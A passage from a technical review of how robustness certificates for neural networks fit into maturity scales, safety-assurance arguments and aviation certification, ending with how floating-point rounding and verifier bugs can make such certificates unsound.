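*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for conventional simulation codes that is hard to apply to neural networks. An engineer invents a solution, works out which equations it solves, and runs the code on those equations with finer and finer grids. Theory predicts how fast the error should shrink. If halving the grid spacing should cut the error to a quarter but only cuts it to a half, there may be a bug. For most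 neural networks, no such rate is known. There is also no general recipe for enlarging a network as the training data grow, and the error often stops falling because networks are hard to train.

Jakeman and colleagues therefore recommend substitutes. Developers can retrain the network with different samples of data, random seeds and starting weights, and report how much the error varies. They can also generate data from a network with known weights and check whether training recovers that network's behaviour. Developers usually check a trained model only by its accuracy on separate test data, and Jakeman and colleagues consider this insufficient. They don't mention formal proof or certified robustness in any of their 16 recommendations.

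A robustness certificate would not fill this gap, despite the shared word "verification". In PCMM, verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly. A certificate shows that the trained network gives a stable answer near one input, but not that training found the right function, since a network trained on wrong labels can be just as stable.

The certificate fits better in the row for uncertainty and sensitivity, which includes how strongly the inputs affect the output near a given point. Analysts usually estimate this from a limited number of runs, whereas a certificate covers every change within the radius. PCMM's cap would then be useful, because however many certificates the team had, this row could not score above 2 if nobody had checked the code that runs the network.

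A certificate would not count as validation, because validation requires real-world measurements. Measurements could, however, help to choose the certificate's radius. Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021) describes a project in which a team studies measurement noise in the inputs to classifiers for electrical or similar test signals. A radius based on such noise would have a physical meaning, unlike a radius of 1/255.

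### Quality scores and readiness levels

Outside Sandia, maturity scales for machine learning mostly grade things other than formal verification. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg, 2025) describes the scale used at Booking.com, a travel website with hundreds of models in operation. Its "robustness" criteria concern whether the service stays available, copes with more traffic and is retrained often enough, and whether at most 10 percent of its automated pipelines fail per quarter. Its "vulnerability" criterion is that developers filter bots out of the input data. Many of these are result criteria with clear thresholds, but none involves adversarial examples or proofs.

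The framework also shows how much depends on the way a scale combines its criteria. Each of 25 attributes gets a gap of 0, 1 or 2, and the quality score is

score = 100 × (1 − sum of the gaps / (2 × 25)).

A system scores 96 if it is perfect except for a gap of 2 in vulnerability. But vulnerability is compulsory at all five maturity levels, so the same system fails to reach even level 1. Castelli and colleagues set the level a system needs according to its importance to the business, for example its share of revenue. They recommend their levels for large organisations without safety-critical applications and say others might choose stricter ones.

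NASA invented Technology Readiness Levels to grade technology for space missions, from level 1, where basic principles have been observed, to level 9, where the system has been proven in operation. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the idea to learned models, with levels from 0 to 9. At level 6, when a model becomes part of a product, the team should collect "adversarial examples to check local robustness". This criterion calls for an activity but sets no radius or pass mark.

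A certificate could also fit at level 7, which recommends metamorphic testing, where developers test whether the outputs for related inputs stand in the right relation. Local robustness is such a relation, and a certificate would prove it for a whole neighbourhood of inputs instead of a few examples. Level 8 has something like an adequacy criterion, because reviewers check every technical and product requirement for a matching validation. If the team had written a robustness requirement, a certificate could be that validation.

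Lavin and colleagues also require a team that changes a deployed model to go back to level 7 or earlier. The rule is sensible, but the check with adversarial examples is at level 6, so a team could retrain a network and return it to service without repeating that check. The retrained network would also need a new certificate, because a proof about the old weights does not apply to the new ones.

*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) defines nine levels for autonomous spacecraft, each with a separate criterion for assurance, meaning how far the developers have shown that the system performs correctly. Tests satisfy most of these criteria. Level 8 requires the system to have passed all necessary "formal tests" for its intended spacecraft and conditions, but "formal" appears to mean official, with no reference to mathematical proof. Safety guarantees appear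 at level 7, where developers may wrap the system in a run-time monitor that can switch to a backup. In the worked example, a neural network docks one satellite with another, and a monitor of this kind is meant to keep the network within bounds. The guarantee comes from the monitor and requires no proof about the network itself.

Hobbs and colleagues rate trust on a second scale, because operators can trust a system more or less than its readiness justifies. Other recent proposals also split maturity into several dimensions. *RAIL* (2026) describes a defence-sector framework that sets minimum thresholds for alignment, justified confidence, governance, human readiness and data readiness. In its case studies, commercial products at level 9 of the NASA scale could score as low as 1. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, rank evidence about bias in AI systems separately for internal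 validity (how the model works) and external validity (whether it is reliable where people use it). A robustness certificate would mainly be evidence of internal validity, so a team with hundreds of certificates might still have no evidence of external validity.

### Schemes that name formal methods

Some older assurance schemes reward formal methods explicitly. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven assurance levels, the highest of which is officially named "formally verified design and tested". To reach that level, a developer has to write a formal specification and prove that the design matches it. This is more than an activity criterion, because the proof has to succeed. A separate document, the security target, specifies which security functions are evaluated, and buyers have to judge for themselves whether those functions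 suit their needs.

This criterion is hard to apply to a neural network because nobody can fully specify what makes a picture a speed-limit sign, whereas a smart card's designer can specify what each part should do. Local robustness is attractive because it needs no such specification, but this also makes it weaker, since a classifier that called every picture a stop sign would be perfectly robust.

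IEC 61508, the basic standard for the functional safety of electronic control systems, sets a level first and then recommends techniques for it, which is the reverse of how a maturity scale works. Its safety integrity levels, from 1 to 4, express how much a safety function demands of the system. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) explains that assessors derive the level from the consequences of faulty behaviour and treat the control system as a black box, so they can use the same procedure if the system contains AI. In its tables of techniques for each level, the standard recommends formal proof for software verification at levels 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at level 4.

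The level therefore comes from the use of the system, as an adequacy criterion would require, but the table still recommends a technique. A developer who follows it has to decide what to prove, which is the difficult part for a neural network. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), a literature review, found that most of the standard's verification activities still make sense for neural networks, but that most need new techniques. It found no strong connection between the research methods and the safety standards, and it listed lack of scalability as a weakness of methods that aim at complete verification. Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, as the results for VGG-16 show, but these improvements do not determine which radius an assessor should demand.

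*Grading the Graders* (2026) proposes levels from L0 to L5 for programs that check the reasoning of language models, so it grades the verifier instead of the product. At L0 a model only checks itself, which is acceptable under the proposal for low-stakes summaries but not for hospital discharge summaries. If errors have serious consequences and a tool can decide the property, the proposal requires L3 or L4. If no tool can decide the property, the verifier cannot rise above L2, and a human must review the output. Users of a verifier should also state exactly which property it checks, on which inputs, and what happens when it cannot decide. These rules would suit robustness certificates well, since "verified" can mean a proof, a statistical guarantee or a report from a program with rounding errors.

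None of the maturity, readiness and assurance scales in the following table awards a level for certified robustness by name.

| Scale | Closest criterion | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| PCMM | Comprehensive sensitivity analysis, level 3 | Activity |
| Booking.com framework | At most 10 percent of pipelines fail per quarter | Result, but about a different kind of robustness |
| Machine-learning readiness levels | Adversarial examples to check local robustness, level 6 | Activity |
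| Space autonomy levels | All necessary tests passed for the intended spacecraft and conditions, level 8 | Result, with adequacy left to the test plan |
| Common Criteria | Formally verified design, level 7 | Result, relative to a stated security target |
| IEC 61508 | Formal proof, highly recommended at level 4 | Activity, with the level derived from use |

### What levels are good for

A scale that ignores adequacy can still be useful. *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, 2013) gives PCMM two main goals, communicating what a simulation can do and helping with planning. Decision makers who would never open a verifier's log file can read a table with six rows. The table also shows which work nobody has done, because everyone can see an empty row for validation, whereas a report on certificates will naturally describe the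 inputs the team verified. Oberkampf and colleagues found that just filling in the table taught assessors about unfamiliar subjects and started conversations with customers that would not have happened otherwise.

Levels can also take little work to assign. Castelli and colleagues provide a program that fills in many of the Booking.com criteria automatically from a model's records. An organisation with hundreds of models can't write a detailed assurance argument for each, but it can use levels to find the models that need attention first.

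Comparability is the weakest part of the case. Six years and two major revisions after the first version of PCMM, Hills and colleagues reported concern that the assessments seemed to have little impact, and continuing concern that they varied significantly in rigor. Two projects at level 2 may therefore have done quite different amounts of work, apart from any difference in what they found.

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) compares five approaches to the credibility of simulations, including PCMM, and finds that they rely largely on developers' self-reports. This is a serious weakness when the model comes from an outside supplier. PCMM has this problem partly because Oberkampf and colleagues deliberately left documentation and traceability out of its levels, reasoning that these only prove that the work exists.

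Robustness certificates have an advantage here because a customer who receives the network can rerun the verifier instead of taking the supplier's word for the result. However, Barbedienne and colleagues note that companies often exchange simulation models in compiled form to protect their know-how. If a supplier delivered a neural network in a form that hid its weights, most verifiers could not analyse it. Randomized smoothing would still work, but only for a customer willing to use the smoothed version.

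### What a level discards

If a scale had a level for formally verified robustness, anyone who saw only the level would not know which of the following very different certificates supported it.

| Detail | One certificate | Another certificate with the same level |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The answer stays the same near one photograph | An aircraft never gets the advice "clear of conflict" when another is approaching from straight ahead |
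| Radius | 2/255 | 8/255, where certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was roughly half as high for the narrower networks |
| Inputs covered | Three chosen pictures | 10,000 test pictures |
| Tool | A sound verifier that analyses the network itself | Randomized smoothing, with a stated probability of error for a modified classifier |

A scale can keep these details by attaching a record to the level. Lavin and colleagues do this with a card for each model that lists its data, intended use, known weak points and main assumptions. Their example, for a program that analyses images of brain tissue, includes a warning that the images in use must come from exactly the same sensors as the training images. A card for the road-sign classifier could state the radius and the share of pictures certified. The reader would then have to judge what these figures are worth, which the level was supposed to make easier.

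Combining levels loses still more information. Oberkampf and colleagues advise against averaging PCMM scores, which they compare to calculating the strength of a chain from the average strength of its links. They recommend reporting the minimum, average and maximum together if managers insist on a summary. For an invented system with four subsystems and 24 scores, these are 0, 1.1 and 2. Lavin and colleagues give a system the level of its least mature part. Both approaches keep a single weak component visible, but neither shows whether one component's errors affect the next.

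Adding more levels would not solve the problem either, because some certificates have no natural order. For example, a colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values between 0 and 1. Certificate A allows every value to change by up to 3/255. Certificate B, from randomized smoothing, allows any change with a Euclidean distance of up to 0.64. Changing every value by 3/255 gives a Euclidean distance of √12,288 × 3/255, or about 1.30, so only A covers that change, while only B covers a change of 0.6 to a single value. Which certificate should get the higher level depends on whether the camera is more likely to produce faint noise across the whole picture or a strong change in one spot.

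## The argument from a robustness certificate to a safety claim

An assurance argument awards no levels, so it has to state what the certificates contribute to the safety claim. For the road-sign classifier, the evidence and the claim might be:

- Evidence: a sound verifier proved local robustness at n pictures of signs, each with a stated perturbation set.
- Claim: the classifier's contribution to one named hazard, the car driving far above the speed limit, is tolerable.

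The claim names a hazard because an error can matter for one hazard and not another. Reading 80 as 30 does not cause speeding but might cause a rear-end collision. "Tolerable" also needs a figure. Suppose the manufacturer accepts one case of speeding per 10 million signs, and the car checks each reading against a map, which catches 99 out of 100 misreadings. The classifier may then misread at most 1 sign in 100,000.

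The five premises lead from the evidence to the claim one step at a time.

| Premise added | What now follows |
|---|---|
| None | The analysed network gives a constant answer throughout each of the n perturbation sets |
| Deployed network | The network in the car does the same |
| Correct label | Its answer is right for every picture in those sets |
| Relevant perturbations | It reads those n signs correctly under the disturbances that occur on real roads |
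| Operational coverage | It misreads the next sign with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 |
| System effect | Misreadings cause speeding at most once per 10 million signs |

Dropping any of them breaks the argument. In each of the following cases the certificates are genuine, but the car is not safe enough:

- Deployed network: engineers round the verified weights to fit a cheaper chip, and the rounded network reads some 30 signs as 80.
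- Correct label: for every picture in the perturbation set around a photograph of a 30 sign, the classifier answers 80.
- Relevant perturbations: the certificates allow changes of 1/255 per pixel, but low sun changes thousands of pixels by 50/255 and turns a 30 into an 80.
- Operational coverage: all n pictures show clean signs in daylight, and the classifier misreads signs at night.
- System effect: the classifier misreads only 1 sign in 100,000, but always at roadworks, which are missing from the map, so the car obeys every misreading.

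Certifying more pictures would help only with operational coverage, and only if the new pictures resemble what the car encounters. If an assessor gives each of the five premises a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25 percent, no matter how reliable the proof is. The car may still be safe if a premise is false, but the manufacturer would need another argument to show it.

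### How AMLAS handles the premises

The AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues divides the case for a learned component into six stages, each with its own argument template: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. It requires every set of safety requirements for a model to cover both performance and robustness, and the template has a separate claim for each. Performance means measures such as accuracy. Robustness means that the model still works well on inputs that differ from its training data but resemble them, for example when a road is flooded or a sensor fails. This is much broader than the local robustness that certificates establish, so they can support only part of the robustness claim.

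The separation prevents a team from presenting certificates as evidence of accuracy. But two separate figures don't show how many pictures are both right and certified. One of the example requirements is that a component should detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Suppose a network is right on 93 percent of the test pictures and has certificates for 90 percent. The 7 percent it gets wrong could all be among the certified pictures, so only 83 percent are sure to be both right and certified. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it counts only the pictures that are both.

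In the verification template, a team can support a requirement by testing, formal verification or both, and must justify its choice. If it tests, it must show that the test data cover a sufficient range of operating conditions and that the test platform resembles the real one. If it uses formal verification, it must justify the proved property in writing and show that the mathematical model in the proof represents the learned network and that the assumptions about the system and its environment are valid.

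A team would have to defend the relevant perturbations premise in the written justification. Hawkins and colleagues consider a bound on input changes meaningful only after someone has translated it into terms that matter in context, such as steering angles. For dirt on a camera lens, they suggest measuring how much blur the network can tolerate. The claim about the mathematical model is essentially the deployed network premise, but they explicitly leave it undeveloped, so the template has a place for that argument but doesn't provide it.

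Operational coverage gets less attention in the formal branch than in the testing branch. A general rule requires verification evidence to cover the relevant kinds of variation, but the formal branch has no separate claim about which inputs the team verified. A team that had certified only three pictures per network, as in the road-sign problems of the 2026 competition, could complete every part of that branch. A reviewer would have to notice the narrow coverage in the underlying records.

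The first stage addresses system effect by deriving the component's requirements from the hazards of the whole system, and the last stage does so by testing the component inside that system. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 speed limit sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30. A developer could therefore halve the total number of errors and still make the car more dangerous. The template assumes that the requirements passed down to the component are correct and leaves the proof to the safety case for the whole system.

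### Earlier patterns for proofs about software

Hawkins and colleagues refer to Habli and Kelly's *A Generic Goal-Based Certification Argument for the Justification of Formal Analysis* (2009) for the validity of the mathematical model. As its title indicates, the paper offers a reusable argument for relying on formal analysis in certification. Denney and Pai (2013), in *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*, automate part of this work by turning the output of a formal tool into a section of an assurance argument that sets out the reasoning behind the result. They demonstrate the method on the autopilot software of an unmanned aircraft.

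The same method would be useful for robustness certificates. A program could fill in the verifier's version, the radius, the list of inputs and the arithmetic the proof assumes, and a reviewer could compare these with the network in the car. The program could not fill in support for the other four premises.

Patterns for conventional software also had less need for some of these premises. A proof that a program never divides by zero normally covers every input the program can receive, so the argument needs no separate premise about operational coverage. The specification defines correct behaviour, so nobody has to label individual inputs. Local robustness has neither advantage, so a team that reuses an older pattern has to add premises about coverage and labels.

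### Checking an argument with a theorem prover

An argument that looks complete in ordinary language may still have missing steps. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, looked for such gaps with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a conclusion only if every step follows from what came before. They studied a network that draws boxes around pedestrians and sometimes misplaces the boxes. They related the position errors to the safety goal and added a conservative processing step to correct the boxes. They wrote an assurance argument that this step was effective and translated it into statements to prove. The proof needed claims and mathematical concepts that were missing from the original argument.

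A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the extra step enlarges every box, and the team claims that each pedestrian is then entirely inside a box. Its evidence is that the original boxes overlap well with the true ones. Developers usually measure overlap as the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. A theorem prover would reject the argument, because nothing connects overlap with enlargement. The missing lemma is that, if the overlap is at least α, the true box can stick out on any side by at most

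(1 − α)/α × the width or height of the predicted box.

At an overlap of 0.5, this is a full width, so the extra step has to make every box three times as wide. The team also needs a claim that every pedestrian gets a box, since the extra step only enlarges existing boxes.

The lemma also shows a conflict with another requirement. Hawkins and colleagues give an example requirement that no box be more than 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the pedestrian. To satisfy both requirements, the network would have to guarantee an overlap above 0.95. This conflict is hard to see if the argument is only that the boxes overlap "well".

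The five-premise argument would need similar work. Before a theorem prover could use the statement that the certified pictures "represent" city traffic, someone would have to define the operational profile and explain how the team drew its pictures from it. Even then, the prover would only check that the claim follows from the premises, and the team would need measurements to determine whether the premises are true.

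Cheng and colleagues also found a limitation in the Dempster–Shafer rules, which some assurance arguments use to combine degrees of belief in separate pieces of evidence. Such a calculation needs particular care if a sub-claim may be missing, because it can still produce a high figure from the sub-claims that are present.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) also calls for evidence about the last step. It says that researchers who propose a safety method should show both that the method evaluates a property of the model effectively and that it reduces the overall rate of safety-related failures. Certified accuracy on a research dataset provides only the first kind of evidence.

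### What aviation standards let a proof replace

Aviation has accepted proofs about conventional software for years. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets requirements by design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down through D, where it would be minor. Its formal methods supplement, DO-333 (2011), lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. They must justify that the method is sound, that they translated the requirements correctly and that their assumptions hold, and they must still run some tests on the target hardware. These rules strongly support the deployed network premise, but they depend on having detailed requirements to prove.

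Neural networks do not fit this scheme well. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a presentation from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, explains that nobody can trace individual weights to requirements. Code coverage is also uninformative, because a few tests can exercise an entire network. Developers therefore need another way to show that training introduced no unintended behaviour, and formal methods are one candidate.

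EASA and Collins Aerospace explored this option in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), published in April 2023. Their example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. According to EASA, the team used formal and statistical methods to check data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The estimates are used for maintenance on the ground, so an error would not directly affect flight control. EASA concluded that the tools needed further development before they could handle models with many inputs.

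Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) verified a similar estimator in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*. Ideally, its requirements would hold for every possible history of sensor readings. To make the proofs manageable, they replaced these global properties with local ones at the points of the test dataset. They left it to future work to gather evidence that this replacement is acceptable and to calculate how much it could miss. This problem of operational coverage remained open even for an application with far fewer input values than a camera image.

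Cofer reports an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network with the verifier Marabou. Like the ACAS Xu problems, the analysis covered whole regions of situations. When two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away, as intended. But the analysis also showed that the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A local robustness check could have certified this wrong decision as stable. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used Marabou to check local robustness in networks that detect faults on board satellites.

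Cofer judged in 2023 that simple networks with a few numerical inputs of known range could qualify even for level A. The developer would need to follow a full assurance process and justify that there is no unintended behaviour, for example with formal methods or extremely dense test data. In Cofer's view, complex vision networks could not yet meet these objectives because of their size and the difficulty of stating requirements for them. Verifiers have since proved local robustness for much larger image networks, but this does not make the requirements easier to state.

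### Local proofs and the meaning of "robustness"

In May 2024, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues compared formal methods with the alternatives in *MLEAP*, a later project for EASA. They concluded that most currently verifiable robustness and stability properties are local, except in some networks with few inputs. They rated formal methods as suitable for checking stability and which states a system can reach, but not well suited to measuring bias or variance. They recommended combining formal methods with statistical and empirical tests to cover as much of the input space as possible. This is sensible advice, but an assurance case would still need an argument that leads from the combined results to a failure rate.

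The consortium also separately assesses the stability of the trained model and of the inference model, the version that will run in the aircraft. This helps support the premise about the deployed network. The conclusions are the consortium's and do not commit EASA, but EASA expects them to support its rulemaking.

Applicants also have to be careful with terms. Galibert and colleagues explain that EASA uses "stability" mainly for behaviour on regular inputs and "robustness" for behaviour on adverse ones, such as rare cases or attacks. Cofer similarly uses "stability" for small disturbances around training examples and "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the conditions the system is designed for. A robustness certificate for an ordinary picture would therefore mostly be evidence of stability, and a team that submitted it under "robustness" might leave the robustness objective unsupported.

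ISO/IEC standards use "robustness" for both. One of them, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It explains how to select, apply and manage these methods, which should help a team state a property precisely and choose a suitable tool. The team still has to decide which radius and which inputs its application requires.

### From a robustness failure to a runway hazard

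The FAA-sponsored report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026) examines the connection between robustness and a hazard in more detail. It considers a hypothetical aircraft that steers itself to the centre of the runway after touchdown. Three cameras each send images to a small neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to it. A flight management system combines the three estimates. Wrong steering could be catastrophic, so the system belongs to level A.

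The argument rests on three "Overarching Properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative basis for approving software that existing standards do not fit:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is what the stakeholders want.
- Correctness: the implementation behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable impact.

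Paul and colleagues list "robustness failure" as one way the network can contribute to the hazard. Noise, tilt or stretching that was missing from the training data leads to a wrong estimate, which can lead to wrong steering. They therefore require the training data to include all known non-adversarial variations that can affect the output. Meeting this requirement does not guarantee that the network has learned to handle those variations. Certificates could provide some evidence that it has, and they fit naturally under Correctness, which connects local properties such as robustness to the safety assessment. Paul and colleagues do not prescribe a method for producing this evidence.

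The example also shows how easily a certificate could cover the wrong input. Before a picture reaches the network, a program crops it, shrinks it and reduces it to 128 brightness values. A certificate for the network would cover changes to these values, not to the camera image. Paul and colleagues assume that somebody verifies this processing separately, and warn that verified properties may no longer hold if the processing on board differs from that used during qualification.

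Innocuity is difficult for neural networks because engineers cannot match parts of a network to requirements. Paul and colleagues therefore allow other components to handle errors that the network cannot detect. The flight management system has to announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This is useful support for system effect only if the networks rarely make the same mistake, because the system does not have to announce a failure when two of them agree on the same wrong position.

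Operational coverage remains the largest gap. The report's open questions include how to quantify the failure probability of a learned model and how to test whether a dataset represents complex operating conditions. The report is research, not FAA policy.

The table compares how far these sources take an applicant who has robustness certificates.

| Source | Premises it helps with most | What the applicant still has to show |
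|---|---|---|
| AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues | Correct label, through the separate performance claim; system effect | Deployed network; that the chosen perturbations are relevant; operational coverage of the certified inputs |
| Habli and Kelly; Denney and Pai | Deployed network | The other four |
| DO-333 | Deployed network | The other four, because a stable answer is not a full requirement |
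| ForMuLA and Kirov and colleagues | Correct label in part, through checks of intended behaviour | Operational coverage beyond the test points; system effect |
| MLEAP, by Galibert and colleagues | Deployed network; operational coverage in part, through added statistical tests | A failure rate; system effect |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | None directly, but it helps to state and prove the property | All five |
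| FAA-sponsored report, by Paul and colleagues | System effect | Relevant perturbations; operational coverage; evidence for each of the report's own premises |

### The status of the aviation rules

The aviation industry has no final standard for machine learning yet, so applicants cannot look up how much weight a certificate carries as evidence. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing one together, as ARP6983 and ED-324. According to Cofer's outline of the draft from 2023, developers must examine generalisation, stability and robustness in the trained model, and then show that the implementation preserves the model's properties. The second step would make the premise about the deployed network an explicit part of approval.

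The draft was open for comments until mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases, which applicants may need most, have a target of June 2027.

EASA's own rules are also unfinished. Its first proposal for AI regulations, published in November 2025, sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal will apply those standards to individual areas of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and in September *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had yet to respond to them.

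## Whether the proof holds for the deployed network

The deployed network premise can fail even if the manufacturer copies the file that the verifier analysed into the car, because the file contains only weights and a list of operations. Most verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, whereas the car's computer rounds after almost every operation. The two results are usually very close, but a certificate covers every input in the perturbation set, including any whose two highest scores are almost tied. For those inputs, rounding could change which score is highest.

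### Why rounding can change an answer

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits. It can store 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, but not 16,777,217. The same three numbers can therefore have two different sums:

- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, because the computer rounds the first result back to 16,777,216
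- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Suppose a classifier computes its score for "30" by adding these three numbers, and its score for "80" is 0.5. It will classify the sign as 80 if the computer adds in the first order and as 30 if it adds in the second. Real networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but they add thousands of terms, and each addition can introduce a small error. Near 10, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about a millionth apart, so two scores whose exact values differ by a ten-millionth can easily come out tied or in the wrong order.

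The network file does not specify the order of addition. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many parallel units, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of pictures in a batch. On some systems, the order changes from one run to the next.

Rounding can also break properties that a proof might rely on. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. It divides x by |x| + 1, and in exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

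### Adversarial examples inside certified regions

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can defeat a certificate. They trained small classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and certified them with MIPVerify, a theoretically complete verifier. For 32 certified images from each dataset, they adjusted the brightness until MIPVerify could only just prove local robustness, so that the perturbation set contained an input with almost tied class scores. They then made tiny random changes to that input, within the certified radius, and checked whether the classification changed.

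Running each network in five ways, with different algorithms and on both CPUs and GPUs, produced 320 cases. In 82 of them, an adversarial example was found that MIPVerify had ruled out. Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

The networks were ordinary, but Jia and Rinard searched for pictures at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so the rate of 82 in 320 does not apply to typical certificates. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the adjusted ones. Loose bounds give some protection here because a verifier that uses them usually returns "unknown" for a near tie. Jia and Rinard could still get a wrong result from CROWN, but only by building a special network.

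### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two meanings of "sound". A theoretically sound verifier certifies a property only if it is true of the network computed in exact arithmetic. A practically sound verifier certifies a property only if it holds for every output the deployed program can produce. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't make it practically sound, because the proof would still describe the exact network.

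They prove that the first kind of soundness does not imply the second, using only a sum of fixed numbers. An interval method that rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up always produces an interval containing the exact sum. That interval also contains the deployed program's result if the program and the verifier add in the same fixed order, with the same number format and rounding. This guarantee fails if the program may use any order. In the example above, a verifier that subtracts first gets exactly 1 without rounding, so its interval contains only 1, but a program that adds the 1 first gets 0.

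A verifier could avoid the problem by finding the orders of addition that give the lowest and highest results. Szász and colleagues show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find these orders, and they suspect that finding them is NP-hard in general. Tighter methods based on linear bounds have the same weakness, because for a plain sum they reduce to interval arithmetic.

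To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues added a small component to a digit classifier. The component's output is constant in exact arithmetic, but in a real program it depends on rounding, and a particular output makes the classifier give wrong answers. One such network had an accuracy of 98.11 percent on the test digits in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another network's accuracy fell from 98.11 to 0.11 percent on the same graphics processor when it received images one at a time instead of in batches of ten.

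They gave these networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, with the first 100 test digits.

| What triggers the wrong answers | Configurations that missed them |
|---|---|
| Number format | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 10 of 10 |

The verifiers included β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, two components of α,β-CROWN. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder network to luck. For example, some verifiers happen to compute wider intervals.

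The hardest network is a debatable case because its hidden behaviour did not appear in any of the eight environments in which Szász and colleagues ran it. They still count the proofs as failures, since nobody can easily list all the orders that a complex system might use. That standard is sensible for a buyer who does not trust the supplier, but a manufacturer that trains its own network and fixes its own hardware could reasonably accept a weaker one.

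### Wrong verdicts without an attacker

Rounding also causes trouble when nobody intends it. In the 2025 verification competition, the organisers reran the verifiers' counterexamples and found some that violated the property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to rounding and had not seen it in earlier competitions. The network's output for the same counterexample changed between machines, which Le and Cao describe less precisely as the same verification giving different results on different hardware.

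The organisers therefore scored the competition twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. Each extra counterexample accepted under the second rule counts against any verifier that reported a proof for the same problem. Incorrect results rose from 55 to 437 for the verifier SobolBox and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule.

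For 2026 the organisers checked all counterexamples with one fixed version of the software. Near misses earned points but could not overturn another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes borderline results repeatable, but that the results still depend on the implementation. They list 1 incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, which decided 3,164 problems, and 94 for NeuralSAT, which decided 2,637. These counts include missing counterexamples, so not every incorrect result is a false proof. A false proof can also go unnoticed if no other verifier finds a counterexample.

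Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to find such unnoticed errors. They trained 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks could not find, so any proof of robustness for one of these cases had to be false. On two networks that average neighbouring values, α,β-CROWN in one configuration reported proofs of robustness for all ten planted cases. The error came from a software library that treated the step between averaging windows as equal to their width. NeuralSAT used the same library and made the same error, so agreement between the two verifiers would not have confirmed the proofs. The developers have since fixed the error.

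A 2023 version of Marabou falsely reported proofs for nearly all the planted cases in transformers. In that year's competition, it had reported proofs for an entire set of transformer problems, and those proofs later turned out to be unsound. Its developers suspect that the connection to an external solver caused the errors, but Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause is unknown.

Certifiers based on Lipschitz bounds can have bugs too. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a published certifier that underestimated the Lipschitz constant when some weights were very small. They rescaled the layers of a digit classifier, leaving its behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported certified accuracy of 98.42 percent at a Euclidean distance of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples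 for 8,682 of the 10,000 test digits.

### Verifying the program itself

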